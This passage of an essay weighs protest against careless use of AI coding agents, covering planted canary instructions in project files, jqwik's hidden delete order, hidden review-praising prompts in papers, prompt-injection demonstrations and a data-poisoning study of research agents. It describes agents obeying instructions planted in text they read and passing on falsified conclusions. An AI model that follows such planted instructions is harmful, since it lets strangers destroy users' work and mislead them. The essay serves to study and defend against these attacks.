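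A canary proves that a particular person submitted work without reading it properly, and does so while they can still learn from it. It proves less about security, because these projects put their canaries among the instructions they publish for coding agents, and an agent working on a project is supposed to follow that project's instructions. An agent that obeyed the line jqwik printed, by contrast, would have been taking orders from text it should only have read. That failure is the one that lets a stranger take over an agent, and Batllet's proposal to replace the line with a harmless instruction would have tested for it.

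Canaries also reach only people who contribute to a library. Most users never do, so its maintainer never sees how their agents behave.

### Deception, humiliation and false positives

Critics called Hashimoto a villain and a gatekeeper, and his approach "sloppy and dishonest". The charge of dishonesty is weak against systemd, whose note explains its purpose to the contributor, but stronger against Ghostty. Anyone could read Ghostty's planted instruction in the project's public files, but a March 2026 copy of the policy doesn't mention it, and the text presents an insult as the contributor's own words. The insult adds nothing to the test, because a neutral sentence would reveal the same lack of review.

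Some canaries involve a lure. *How a hidden prompt injection in CONTRIBUTING.md* describes a popular project that promised to fast-track contributions from automated agents if they marked themselves as such. The project found that bots had written 40% of the contributions it received. If there was no fast track, the maintainers lied to the agents, and the people behind those agents might also have read the promise and believed it.

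When a volunteer suggested a canary for the operating system NuttX in February, Jean (2026) replied sarcastically that the project might as well delete Claude Code from contributors' computers. The worry is that a project that plants one instruction has no clear place to stop. But there is a fairly clear line between the two, because a canary marks work that someone has chosen to send to the project, while deletion destroys things that have nothing to do with it. In June another volunteer, Ludovico Toscano, suggested that the mapping program QGIS copy Ghostty's idea, in a proposal quoted in *Tightening AI submission policy?* (Fischer, 2026). Toscano (2026) later explained that he didn't want to drive people away, only to let maintainers see at once that a contributor hadn't read the code. If other projects copy a harmless canary, the worst result is a lot of odd sentences.

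False positives are a more practical problem. NetworkManager's word shows that an AI wrote the message, but the contributor may have checked the code carefully and let the agent write only the covering note. Even a careful reader can overlook one line. Suppose a project receives 200 contributions made with agents, 120 of them unread. If the canary catches 80% of the unread ones, and 5% of careful contributors overlook it, the project flags 96 careless people and 4 careful ones. If people improve and only 20 of the 200 are unread, it flags 16 careless people and 9 careful ones, so more than a third of its accusations are wrong.

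In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, De Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the contributions to his project now involve AI. He says that AI-written fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right over the past year. Better code doesn't prove that people are reading it, but a maintainer who assumes that AI use means carelessness will be wrong increasingly often.

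How much a false positive matters depends on the penalty. A careful contributor who misses systemd's note can delete a line and carry on. Ghostty adds people who submit bad AI work to a public list, which blocks all their future contributions and which other projects may use too. A ban like that should require more evidence than one overlooked sentence.

Churchill points out that canaries work for the same reason that planted instructions are dangerous. He advises people to treat instructions from other people's projects as untrusted, and to limit what an agent can do through controls that no text can change. If everyone followed this advice, canaries would catch fewer people, and the people who write them would have little reason to object.

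### Hidden text in peer review

Scientists have had a similar argument about peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers before publication. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers, from 14 institutions in eight countries, that contained hidden instructions for AI systems to review them favourably. One author defended this as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who leave the reviewing to AI.

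An author who hides text telling a reviewer's AI to praise the paper can't use the saboteur's defence that the act exposes carelessness. If a lazy reviewer had relied on the AI, the author would have gained from the carelessness instead of exposing it. Hidden text that made the AI use an unusual phrase would have exposed the carelessness without giving the author an advantage.

In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, so that a review written by an AI would contain telltale phrases. In March the organisers announced that they had detected AI use in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had explicitly agreed not to use it. People checked the flagged reviews by hand. The conference then rejected 497 papers submitted by these reviewers, about 2% of all submissions.

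ICML's test was fairer than most because the reviewers had accepted a specific rule and the phrases were very unlikely to appear by chance, but it missed anyone who used AI without pasting in the file or who noticed the phrases and removed them. Most papers in this field have several authors, so the penalty meant that people who had broken no rule lost a publication because of a colleague's review. The organisers could have avoided this by penalising only the reviewers themselves. The canary itself does no damage, but the people who use one still have to respond fairly to what it finds.

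### Demonstrations under control

Researchers can show that agents are unsafe without waiting for a careless user. In 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, showed that coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI could run an attacker's program while checking someone else's software for security flaws. Neither company's disclosure policy covered the problem, but the institute contacted both and offered to help them confirm it. It removed the harmful part from the version it published and offers the original only to AI companies and researchers who ask for it.

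The institute chose to warn users quickly rather than wait for a fix, because it believes nobody can fix the flaw in the models themselves. That is defensible, but its brief explains the attack in considerable detail, which helps attackers as well as defenders. A shorter account would have supported its recommendations just as well.

The institute advises organisations with safety-critical work not to let any agent that can run code or reach sensitive systems read untrusted material. It doesn't consider human approval a sufficient safeguard, because people who approve requests all day stop paying attention. It also urges governments to reconsider plans to speed up the use of AI in cyber defence, including an American executive order of June 2026. A demonstration alone can support the first recommendation, but the last depends on whether defensive AI prevents more break-ins than it causes,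 which a successful attack in a test can't show.

According to the brief, Claude Code stopped the jqwik instruction but other agents did not. The brief gives no details of those runs, so this doesn't show that anyone lost work. Researchers could use disposable files to test in an afternoon which agents follow the instruction, without releasing anything to the public.

0DIN, a Mozilla programme that looks for flaws in AI systems, has shown that outsiders could gain access to a developer's computer through Claude Code. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection*, an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, doesn't mention whom 0DIN told first, what it withheld or what policy it favoured, so 0DIN's precautions are hard to compare with AI Now's. The entry classifies the test as an incident that directly harmed developers, although it describes only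 researchers demonstrating what attackers could do. Anyone who measures the harm AI does by counting such entries will therefore include some demonstrations that were meant as warnings.

### Poisoning data without spreading it

People who poison data in protest could learn a lot from *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026). The researchers wanted to know whether someone could mislead honest scientists by publishing falsified data for AI agents to find. They altered real datasets on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. Then, without mentioning any dataset, they asked three leading agents to research those subjects.

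In 49.56% of 450 runs, the agent reached the false conclusion and reported it without a caveat. It flagged the manipulation in only 6%. Google's agent failed in 62.0% of its runs, Anthropic's in 55.3% and OpenAI's in 31.3%. Sometimes an agent found both the real data and the false version, and criticised the real data.

No scientist or member of the public saw the falsified datasets. The researchers kept them in private storage that only their own agents could search, and made it look public to the agents. They have published their code, but the datasets and the results based on them are password-protected, and people have to request access.

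This control also let the researchers test a remedy, which a saboteur can't do. In a second set of 450 runs, they told some agents to behave like careful, sceptical scientists, and the attack still fully succeeded in 16.67% of those runs. When agents also had to check where each dataset came from and whether it agreed with related data, the attack never fully succeeded. Agents still used the false data in 40% of those runs, but never presented its conclusions without reservations. Scientists who read the study can adopt these checks immediately, whereas someone who discovers that a model has learned from Poison Fountain isn't given a remedy.

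The drawback of private storage is that the experiment can't measure how often an agent would find a falsified dataset among everything on the open internet. A journalist's stunt in February 2026 gives a partial answer. Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes the journalist, Thomas Germain, who spent 20 minutes writing a false article on his own website about technology reporters who excel at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the claim, but Claude was not.

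Unlike the researchers, Germain fed false information to products that the public was using. He kept the harm very small by choosing a subject that no sensible person would act on. The lie was mostly about himself, the real journalists he named had agreed to it, and he then explained it in public. He needed real systems to make his point, and could hardly have made it with less harm. His test showed that a single web page can change what some chatbots tell people, but it couldn't show that they would be as easy to manipulate about medicine, where many better sources would contradict a new page.

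Controlled demonstrations mainly reach companies, officials and people who already follow the subject. A programmer who leaves an agent unsupervised may never hear of these demonstrations, or may assume their own agent would do better.

### Refusing openly

Someone who objects to AI itself has little use for a security test, but they can refuse to take part. Maintainers can reject AI-written contributions, just as they can reject any others. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *NEWS* (2026), the part of the Linux kernel project where new developers usually start no longer accepts patches written by AI. Ghostty accepts AI contributions from outsiders only for problems its maintainers have already agreed to fix, and closes unsolicited ones immediately.

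A ban like this states what the maintainers will accept and saves them work, and everyone who wants to contribute will encounter it. But it doesn't prove anything about AI or control what people do elsewhere, and it depends partly on contributors' honesty, since a maintainer often can't tell who wrote a patch. In October 2026, by contrast, the wider kernel project stopped requiring people to declare AI use (Posch, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, 2026). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called a ban on AI "utterly stupid", according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Unlike saboteurs, protesters who refuse openly have to accept it if most of their colleagues disagree.

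Refusal also disadvantages people who did nothing careless. In Continue's *We're Losing Open Contribution* (2026), a developer who has contributed to open source for twenty years laments that it is becoming harder for newcomers to join. Gooding (2026), in *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*, reports that ESLint has stopped paying contributors and that other projects, including Rust and curl, are tightening their rules. A beginner who would have learned by fixing small bugs loses that chance. Still, nobody has a right to have a volunteer review their code, so the maintainers don't wrong the beginner by declining.

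Licence terms reach further, because they apply to users as well as contributors. An author can release the next version under a licence that forbids running it with coding agents. This restriction on use means the licence wouldn't count as open source, and some companies and Linux distributions would stop using the package, which would make the author's objection very clear. But the new terms wouldn't affect versions already released, and the people most likely to obey them are those who read licences, and they are probably not the careless ones. If someone ignored the terms, the author could complain or sue, and a court would hear both sides before anyone lost anything.

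An author can also stop working, which is a long-established form of peaceful protest. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that a reviewer gave up part of his work because poor AI-written patches were wasting too much of his time. This affects the project's users only gradually, as reviews slow down.

Withdrawing the software itself can do more harm. In March 2016 a programmer who had quarrelled with npm removed all his JavaScript packages from it. One of them, left-pad, had only 11 lines of code, but so many other packages relied on it that builds failed around the world until npm restored it. He removed only his own code and destroyed nobody's files, yet the disruption was much greater than any known to have followed from jqwik. npm then restricted authors' freedom to remove packages. An author who wants to quit without such disruption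 can announce a date and keep the old versions available.

### Does it take a real loss?

A saboteur may accept all this and still say that harmless methods don't work, because people change only when they lose something. Hashimoto's experience gives this some support. If his canary still catches people all the time, even after programmers argued about it in public, then people haven't learned much from seeing others embarrassed.

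But the saboteur needs strangers to learn from one victim's lost files, and it isn't obvious why they would when they ignore a ban. Nobody appears to have checked whether the people Hashimoto banned now read their agents' work, or compared them with people who had lost files. The commentator in the video thought the canary might do the people it affected some good. He considered it a milder lesson than having their passwords stolen, which an attacker could have done by exploiting the same carelessness.

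The people Hashimoto banned lost access to a project, and the ICML reviewers whose papers the conference rejected lost a place at it. In both cases, what they lost belonged to the people who took it away. So even if only a real loss changes behaviour, that doesn't mean anyone has to destroy a stranger's work. A protester can instead withdraw a benefit they were free to withhold.

Withholding work or access as a protest affects only people who want something from the protester. A programmer who runs an agent at work and never contributes to any project has little to lose except access to a new version of a library. The saboteur's argument is strongest in this case, because no harmless act by an outsider is likely to affect that programmer much. However, the programmer's employer can immediately remove the agent's access to customer records, and a customer can refuse to sign a contract until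 the employer does so.

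## Does sabotage make AI use safer?

Harmless protest may never reach a programmer who leaves an agent unsupervised at work. This is a reason to prefer sabotage only if sabotage reaches such people and changes what they do.

The ideal measure would be a fall in serious accidents, but these have too many causes for anyone to trace the effect of one protest. Any of three smaller changes would still be good evidence of safer use: deployers (the people and organisations that put agents to work) limit what agents can do, vendors make agents harder to mislead, or someone with authority changes the rules, for example by banning destructive instructions from a package store. Attention alone isn't evidence of safer use, although Link counted it as success. Changes that would have happened anyway don't count either, because the benefit in the earlier inequality depends on the difference between p1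 and p0.

### After jqwik

After finding Link's line, Batllet's team stopped using jqwik. That protected the team from Link but didn't limit what its agent could delete. The team may have seen no need for limits, since Claude Code had refused the order.

Snyk responded to the affair with the advice that a saboteur with a safety motive would want developers to hear. It told them not to run agents with the developer's full privileges, to restrict agents' ability to change files while tests run, and to treat anything a tool prints as untrusted. Snyk was repeating existing advice, and OpenAI had already told users to give agents only the access they need. There appears to be no public data on whether anyone followed Snyk's advice. Vendors could find out by comparing how many users restricted their agents before and after the story broke.

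There is little sign that the protest improved vendors' defences. Claude Code resisted the line when it first encountered it, so that defence already existed. Opus 5 did well in tests two months later, but vendors had been working on the problem for much longer. In December 2025, for example, Google said it was training its models to resist prompt injection. The AI Now Institute's claim that other agents failed to stop the jqwik line may have alerted their vendors to a weakness, but a private test could have done the same.

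A week after the release, Snyk listed several unanswered questions, including whether an agent's vendor is liable if the agent obeys such an instruction while working for a paying customer. Link's protest made that question more pressing, which may eventually lead to a rule.

### After Amazon Q

The Amazon Q break-in more plausibly made something safer, because Amazon fixed the credential that let the intruder in. But Amazon would have needed the same fix if the intruder had planted an ordinary virus, and the fix didn't limit what the assistant could do on a customer's computer.

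Evidence of a wider effect is harder to find. Five months after the Amazon incident, Lazzaro (2025) wrote in *AI coding tools exploded in 2025* that it had sent a "shock wave of concern" through the security and developer worlds. GitHub told Lazzaro that its rules for agents included preventing irreversible changes, and Google said it checked agents' planned actions and sometimes asked users to confirm them. These are the right kind of defences, but neither company credited the Amazon incident for them in its statement.

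Both companies had other reasons to act. In 2025, researchers found serious flaws that exposed coding tools from Cursor, GitHub and Google to prompt injection, and criminals exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building agents. A vendor that tightened its defences that year could have been responding to any of these.

Not all users had learned to be careful, either. Adam Meyers, head of intelligence at the security company CrowdStrike, told Lazzaro that the real risk was developers who deploy hundreds of lines of AI-written code without checking them. This is one expert's impression, but it is what we would expect if the lesson hadn't spread far.

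### Firesheep, the best precedent

The Morris worm led to the founding of the CERT Coordination Center, but only because it did far more harm than Morris intended. Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser, is a better precedent for people who want to force a safety improvement. The programmer Eric Butler released it in autumn 2010 to expose a weakness that many large websites had ignored.

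These sites encrypted a user's password at login but sent most later traffic unencrypted, including the cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the user to the site. Anyone on the same open Wi-Fi network could copy the cookie and use the account. The remedy was to use HTTPS, which encrypts everything that passes between a browser and a site, for the whole visit instead of only for the password.

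Butler's *Firesheep, a day later* lists tools from 2007, 2008 and 2009 that had exploited the same weakness as Firesheep. Each got some press before people forgot about it. Firesheep did nothing new, but it was so easy to use that people downloaded it more than 129,000 times in just over a day. Butler wrote that "true success will be when Firesheep no longer works at all."

Some companies reacted quickly. Butler and Gallagher reported in *Firesheep, three weeks later* that GitHub, Dropbox and two smaller services had taken steps to protect their users. Hotmail had started offering full encryption, but users had to turn it on. Facebook, which attracted most of the press coverage, had not yet changed.

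### How much credit does it deserve?

Firesheep was probably a major reason the smaller services made changes within weeks, after years of inaction. Its influence on the largest sites is less clear.

Gmail made HTTPS the default in January 2010, months before Firesheep existed. According to eWeek's *Twitter Enables HTTPS for All Users*, Google did so after outsiders intercepted Gmail login information.

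Facebook was already testing encryption when Firesheep appeared and hoped to offer it as an option within months, according to a spokesperson quoted in Adweek's *Facebook Admits it Can't Yet Protect Users from Firesheep*. It introduced the option in January 2011. By then it had another reason to hurry, because internet providers in Tunisia were recording their customers' Facebook passwords. Al-Bab's *Tunisia and Facebook* (2011) describes how Facebook moved all its Tunisian traffic to HTTPS within five days of realising what was happening. Silicon UK's *Why Egypt Needs Facebook’s Privacy Protection* concluded that the worldwide option was partly a response to the Tunisian attack.

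Twitter announced in August 2011 that it would make HTTPS the default, and finished the change the following year. EPIC's *Twitter Adopts Privacy Enhancing Technique, Defaults to HTTPS* (2011) traced the decision to security failures, including two incidents in which hackers gained administrative control of the service. Those incidents led to a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission that required Twitter to improve its security.

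Firesheep still made the weakness much harder to ignore. In February 2011, US senator Chuck Schumer named Firesheep when he called on major websites to switch to HTTPS, according to Fox Business' *Sen. Schumer Calls for Increased Public WiFi Security*. SC Magazine called Firesheep a turning point. But in August, Sobrier (2011), in *The Web Has Still Not Switched To SSL-only*, called the improvements so far "very small steps", partly because sites usually left the new HTTPS option switched off.

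Firesheep also put users at risk. The Harvard Crimson's *A Woolly Decision* (2010) accepted that Butler meant well but objected that the tool let inexperienced hackers take over other people's accounts. Any estimate of the good it did has to subtract that harm.

Even so, Firesheep was closer to publishing an unfixed flaw than to protest sabotage. Butler didn't take over anyone's account, and his plan didn't require anyone else to. A 2011 incident was more like sabotage. *HTTPS enabled by default* recounts that someone on the open Wi-Fi at a TED conference got into the actor Ashton Kutcher's Twitter account and posted messages in favour of encryption. Twitter did adopt HTTPS later, but a regulator was already demanding better security, so it is hard to give the prank much credit.

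### A weakness with a known fix

Butler's pressure had a good chance of working because the sites knew what to do. HTTPS also took little computing power, at least for Google. Dark Reading's *Facebook Boosts Security With SSL Encryption* quotes a Google engineer who said in July 2010 that it accounted for less than 1% of the processor load on the company's front-end machines.

Facebook found the change harder. According to its *Secure browsing by default* (2013), it had to give outside developers 150 days to make their apps compatible, and HTTPS could add 0.6 seconds to a first connection from Jakarta. Facebook didn't finish making HTTPS the default until July 2013, more than two and a half years after Firesheep's release. HTTPS was a known remedy and still took that long, so a protester shouldn't expect quick results where no complete remedy exists.

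Prompt injection has no fix equivalent to HTTPS. Butler could test whether a site was safe by running Firesheep, but giving an agent the jqwik line can't show that the agent is safe, because an agent that refuses one planted instruction may obey a different one.

Partial remedies exist, such as limiting which files an agent can change, but each deployer has to adopt them unless the vendor makes them the default. At Facebook, for example, about 35% of users turned on HTTPS while it was optional, despite the publicity, but virtually all traffic to the main website used it once it was the default.

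If programmers behave like Facebook's users, frightening them won't make most of them change their agents' settings, while safer default settings in one popular agent could protect nearly everyone who uses it. Programmers understand the danger better than most Facebook users did. But they also have more reason to turn a safeguard off, because an agent that keeps stopping to ask permission is less useful.

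### What disruptive protest does to public support

Sabotage might also work indirectly, by winning public support for stricter rules. Psychologists have studied how people react to disruptive protests, but mostly protests for other causes. *Go Mobilize* looks for lessons for AI campaigners in the European protests against genetically modified food. It noted, after the first AI safety protests of 2023, that there had been no significant research on how well they work.

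In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff report six experiments on how people respond to extreme protest, meaning protest they see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia. The causes included animal rights and opposition to abortion, and the tactics included blocking highways and vandalizing property. Participants supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics, and in five of the six experiments they also supported its central cause less. They tended to see the extreme actions as immoral, and so felt less connected to the protesters.

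Even sympathisers reacted this way. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Activist's Dilemma* reports that liberals became less supportive of anti-Trump protesters who blocked traffic. The researchers also surveyed 121 activists, 114 of whom were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action. These activists expected it to increase public support. If protesters against AI make the same mistake, they will underestimate the backlash, b in the inequality.

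Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that everyone in these experiments learned about the protest, whereas in real life an extreme protest gets far more coverage than a mild one. An extreme protest might therefore win more support overall even if it persuades a smaller share of those who hear about it. That is a fair criticism, but wide coverage helps only if people who hear of the act become more sympathetic on average, and it makes matters worse if they become more hostile.

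Extreme tactics may also help other people in the same movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments that tested this with 2,772 participants. In the second experiment, participants read about one climate group and then about a peaceful group that was the same for everyone. Some participants read that the first group held peaceful marches. Others read that it damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

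People who had read about the violent group supported it less, but they gave the peaceful group an average support score of 73.2, compared with 69.3 among those who had read about two peaceful groups. The peaceful group seemed less radical by comparison. The difference is small, about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores varied). The first experiment, on animal rights, found a similar effect. Radical tactics produced the effect reliably, but radical aims did not. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have exaggerated the contrast because participants read about the two groups one after the other.

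Newer research on climate protest is more favourable to disruption. In an experiment described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), extreme protests made people more concerned about climate change and more inclined to act than moderate protests did. Support for the activists fell, but support for the cause did not. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* found that reading a single article about a British protest had weak effects, and that public attitudes had become less pro-environmental over the same period.

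In these studies, people disliked those who used extreme tactics, but the results differ on whether the cause lost support too. This may depend on how settled people's opinions are. Most adults have already formed a view on climate change, and one protest may not change it. Fewer people have thought about how much access a coding agent should have, so first impressions could matter more.

### From street protest to hidden damage

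These results apply only loosely to sabotage like jqwik's. Participants in the experiments read about protests by groups with stated aims, while a programmer whose files disappear may not know that a protest has taken place. People who learn about the sabotage later may judge it more harshly than a blocked road, because jqwik's author tried to hide the instruction from the people it could hurt. If moral disapproval drives the loss of support, as Feinberg and colleagues found, concealment probably increases the loss.

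Sabotage could still benefit moderates. After the jqwik affair, a maintainer who merely bans AI-written contributions may look reasonable. But maintainers who use canary instructions might suffer, because their method resembles Link's. Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents can reduce or even reverse the benefit by persuading the public that moderates and radicals belong together. That would be easy when both groups plant instructions for AI agents, even though the canary instructions are harmless.

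The experiments also measured opinions and intentions, but safer AI use depends on what people do with their agents. A programmer might agree with Link without changing anything, or restrict an agent despite despising him.

### Which kinds of pressure have changed AI systems?

Pi and colleagues offer more direct evidence about AI, because they looked at what institutions did after people challenged them. By their coding, institutions abandoned the disputed system or project in 16 of the 43 cases, while six had produced only a symbolic result or none. These figures aren't success rates for protest in general, since the researchers chose well-documented, high-profile cases. They also left out people who try to subvert AI systems without making demands, so the study can't show that sabotage fails.

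Four disputes ended within a year of starting. In each, the harm was obvious, people could trace it to a particular institution's decision, and the institution had an easy alternative, which suggests that these conditions help. In December 2020, for instance, Stanford's hospital system used an algorithm that left frontline staff out of the first round of COVID-19 vaccinations. Staff protested, and within days the hospital apologised and put people in charge of the decisions.

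By contrast, an open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments and a hunger strike against Anthropic achieved little or nothing by the study's measure. Those who wrote the letter warned about harms that had mostly not happened yet and asked an entire industry to change course. A protester who wants all careless use of agents to stop faces much the same problem.

In the cases where harm led to safer use of AI, the harm came from the institution's own decisions, so those cases don't show that harm from sabotage would work too. When Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about a fare, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the customer. The airline then updated the system. The customer could blame Air Canada because nobody else had caused the mistake. The airline would have had a much better excuse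 if a stranger had planted the false answer.

Enforcement mattered too. European regulators fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI a total of €95.7 million. It has avoided paying most of this by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction. In 2012, people in Idaho who relied on Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, challenged the state's formula for setting their care budgets. The state agreed in 2017 to replace the formula, but still hadn't fully done so by 2026. A saboteur has even less power to make anyone keep a promise, because institutions can treat the sabotage as a crime and the saboteur has no legal claim to enforce.

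### What if only the vendors learn?

Sabotage could also make users more confident in their agents without changing their habits. A vendor might train its agent to recognise the jqwik line and similar protests, refuse to act on them, and tell the user it had done so. The user would then have no reason to change anything.

If a protest prompts the vendor to teach its agent to distrust instructions in any tool output, the agent really is safer, and the protester could fairly claim some credit. But if the agent learns only to recognise familiar protest texts, it will look safer than it is. To find out which it has learned, the vendor would have to test it with instructions it hasn't seen in training.

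The earlier worry that people will take more risks with a more resistant agent applies even when the agent has really improved. Suppose an agent obeys 2% of the hostile instructions it meets, and its owner loses ten hours of work each time. Training halves the rate to 1%. The owner is reassured by a few refusals and gives the agent access to three times as much, so each failure now loses 30 hours of work. The expected loss per hostile instruction rises from 12 minutes to 18.

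## Does sabotage erode trust in shared software and data?

Batllet's team lost no files to jqwik, but it stopped using the library because it no longer trusted Link. If sabotage makes many people less willing to rely on one another's work, that harm is part of the backlash, b, and could outweigh any gain in safety.

### Why programmers trust strangers

*DCI* (2026), a paper on assessing software packages, distinguishes trust, which is a belief about someone, from trustworthiness, which is a quality that person has or lacks. A programmer can therefore trust a maintainer who doesn't deserve it, or distrust one who does. The paper also cites organisational research that defines trusting people as accepting that they could hurt you, whether or not you can monitor them.

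Programmers accept this because monitoring would take too much time. Estimates cited in *Analyzing the Availability of E-Mail Addresses for PyPI Libraries* (2026) put open-source components at 80% to 90% of the code in commercial systems. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) examines 39 Python libraries and finds that they bring in 88 further packages, with 128 maintainer accounts and 1.46 million lines of code. Someone reading 200 lines an hour would need about four years of full-time work to read it all once, and much of it would have changed by then.

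People rely on a software library's reputation when deciding whether to trust it. Treude (2022) explains in *'Protestware' is on the rise, with programmers self-sabotaging their own code* that a library earns this reputation slowly, as programmers see what it can do and how its maintainers respond to reported faults.

Installing updates without checking them is usually sensible, as an invented example shows. Suppose one update in 10,000 is hostile and causes a project 1,000 hours of work, and that checking an update takes an hour and catches half of the hostile ones. Checking then saves an average of three minutes per update, far less than the hour it takes. It is worthwhile only if at least one update in 500 is hostile. If a few notorious betrayals convince people that the risk is that high, 10,000 projects that use the same package will spend a total of 10,000 hours checking each update,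 though nearly all updates are still harmless. The maintainers who caused the alarm will do almost none of this work.

### What a check on origin can't detect

Security tools can check who published a package and whether it was built from the published source code. These checks can expose an outsider who tampers with a package before it reaches users. They would not have flagged jqwik 1.10.0, because Link was its rightful maintainer, released it in the usual way, and published the matching source code.

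SLSA, a security standard for building and distributing software, lists producers who deliberately harm their users as a threat, but offers no direct defence against them. An earlier draft, *Source integrity threats*, describes trust in the producer as "an important but separate property from integrity". In its example, the author of a popular extension sells it to someone who then makes it secretly mine bitcoin at the users' expense, so the harmful version has a legitimate origin.

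A second reviewer might catch such a change, but many libraries have only one maintainer. Judging intent is also hard. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) reports that several industry participants at a meeting said they assume any change to a program could be malicious, including changes to software they get from others. But they had trouble saying where trust could safely begin. Some brought up the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who suggested in his Turing Award lecture that trusting the people who wrote a program may matter more than trusting any statement that it is safe.

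### How people reacted to colors.js and es5-ext

In January 2022, the maintainer of colors.js and faker.js, two popular JavaScript libraries, sabotaged both with endless loops. Programs that used colors.js printed gibberish after the words "Liberty Liberty Liberty". This affected users of an Amazon development kit, among others. He invited big companies to offer him a six-figure contract or make their own copy. Two months later, the maintainer of another library, es5-ext, added a call for peace to it without deliberately causing damage.

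*Developer Reactions to Protestware in Open Source Software* compares these protests with two ordinary security emergencies: a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java library, and the hijacking of a maintainer's account to release malicious versions of the ua-parser package. The researchers followed links from the original GitHub discussions, collected posts from GitHub, Reddit and Hacker News, and counted how many developers had joined the discussions on GitHub after one, seven and fourteen days.

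| | colors.js | es5-ext | Log4j | ua-parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers on GitHub after 1 day | 9 | – | 24 | 21 |
| After 7 days | 136 | 37 | 55 | 50 |
| After 14 days | 139 | 155 | 56 | 56 |
| Reddit posts after 1 day | 53 | – | 2 | 146 |
| After 7 days | 129 | – | 50 | 191 |

The researchers conclude that news of protestware spreads faster on GitHub and news of vulnerabilities spreads faster on social media, but their figures are mixed. Both vulnerabilities drew more developers on GitHub on the first day than colors.js did, and colors.js drew more Reddit posts than Log4j. The researchers also time the protests from when the maintainer changed the code, before most people could have noticed, but time the vulnerabilities from a published warning.

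*Going Viral* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier summary of the same project, drew on more sources, including Twitter. By its count, news of colors.js reached 10,000 developers almost 53 days sooner than news of ua-parser. The full study counts far fewer people, partly because the team decided that following every mention overstated the spread. By either count, a maintainer's protest can get as much attention as a serious security incident.

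*Going Viral* also classified 684 posts about the two protests, in colors.js and es5-ext. About 68% took no clear side, 21% opposed the protest and 11% supported it. Morality came up in 19% of posts, the philosophy of open source in 15% and the law in 8%. Another 21% concerned the protester's reputation as a maintainer, and 13% attacked him personally. About a third gave practical help, such as which version still worked. Opinions made up half of the posts about colors.js and 77.3% of those about es5-ext, where fewer people had anything to repair.

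### Did projects stop using the software?

People who are angry at a maintainer may still keep the package. The researchers looked at 146 projects that depended on colors.js and came up in the discussions. Of these, 15% removed it, 77% changed nothing, and most of the rest moved to a newer version.

Compared with that 15%, only 6% of projects in the full study removed ua-parser and 6% removed Log4j, so projects dropped the sabotaged package more than twice as often as the vulnerable ones. *Going Viral* suggests the opposite because it says 82% of projects abandoned ua-parser, when those projects had upgraded to a repaired version. The full study also describes developers as less likely to abandon protestware, despite its own figures. Neither conclusion is secure, because there were only 18 ua-parser projects and 29 Log4j projects, so 6% is just one or two projects.

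*In War and Peace* listed the effect of protestware on trust as an open question in 2022, and these studies don't answer it because none of them measures a lasting fall in trust. A project that kept colors.js may have forgiven its maintainer, but it may also have been inactive, had no good substitute, or already been set to use an older, working version. A project that removed it may trust every other package as much as before. To detect a lasting fall, researchers would have to ask programmers about their trust before and after a protest, or track for years afterwards how carefully they check updates.

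After the node-ipc affair, a GitHub user wrote that the trust that open source depends on was "practically gone". The colors.js figures suggest this was an exaggeration, since most projects carried on. But people can keep using software they trust less because replacing it is expensive. They would then check it more and worry more, which a count of removed packages doesn't measure.

### Where the Open Source Initiative draws the line

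In March 2022, the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source, responded to the protests over Ukraine with *Open source 'protestware' harms Open Source*. The OSI supported maintainers who display a message, calling this a non-violent and creative form of protest that can be effective. It condemned code that destroys data, because such code harms opponents of the war as readily as supporters. It suggested that maintainers put their messages in the notes that accompany code changes, or share accurate news on the pages where users report faults.

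The OSI also predicted that vandalism would eventually damage the projects and people responsible. The case of faker.js fits that prediction, since a team of developers from several companies now maintains it in place of the man who sabotaged it. The OSI said that all of open source suffers too, but this is harder to show.

The distinction is sound, but a protest intended only as a message can still do harm. Checkmarx's *New Protestware Found Lurking in Highly Popular NPM Package* notes reports that early versions of es5-ext's peace message broke the installation process. The order to delete in jqwik was itself only a message, but by the OSI's reasoning it still counts as destructive, because its purpose was to make a program destroy people's work rather than to tell those people anything.

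### A test on Linux's reviewers

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip security flaws into Linux by disguising them as small improvements. They wanted to improve how Linux developers review changes. They sent four changes, called patches, under false names. One turned out to be correct because the researchers had misunderstood the code they were trying to break. Reviewers stopped the other three.

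The test therefore harmed no users, but it used up volunteers' time. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later investigated, and Lu (2021), one of the researchers, included its full report in an email. One reviewer had taken the sender for a beginner and tried to teach them how to do it properly, while the sender knew all along that the patch was bad. The board called this especially hurtful coming from a university.

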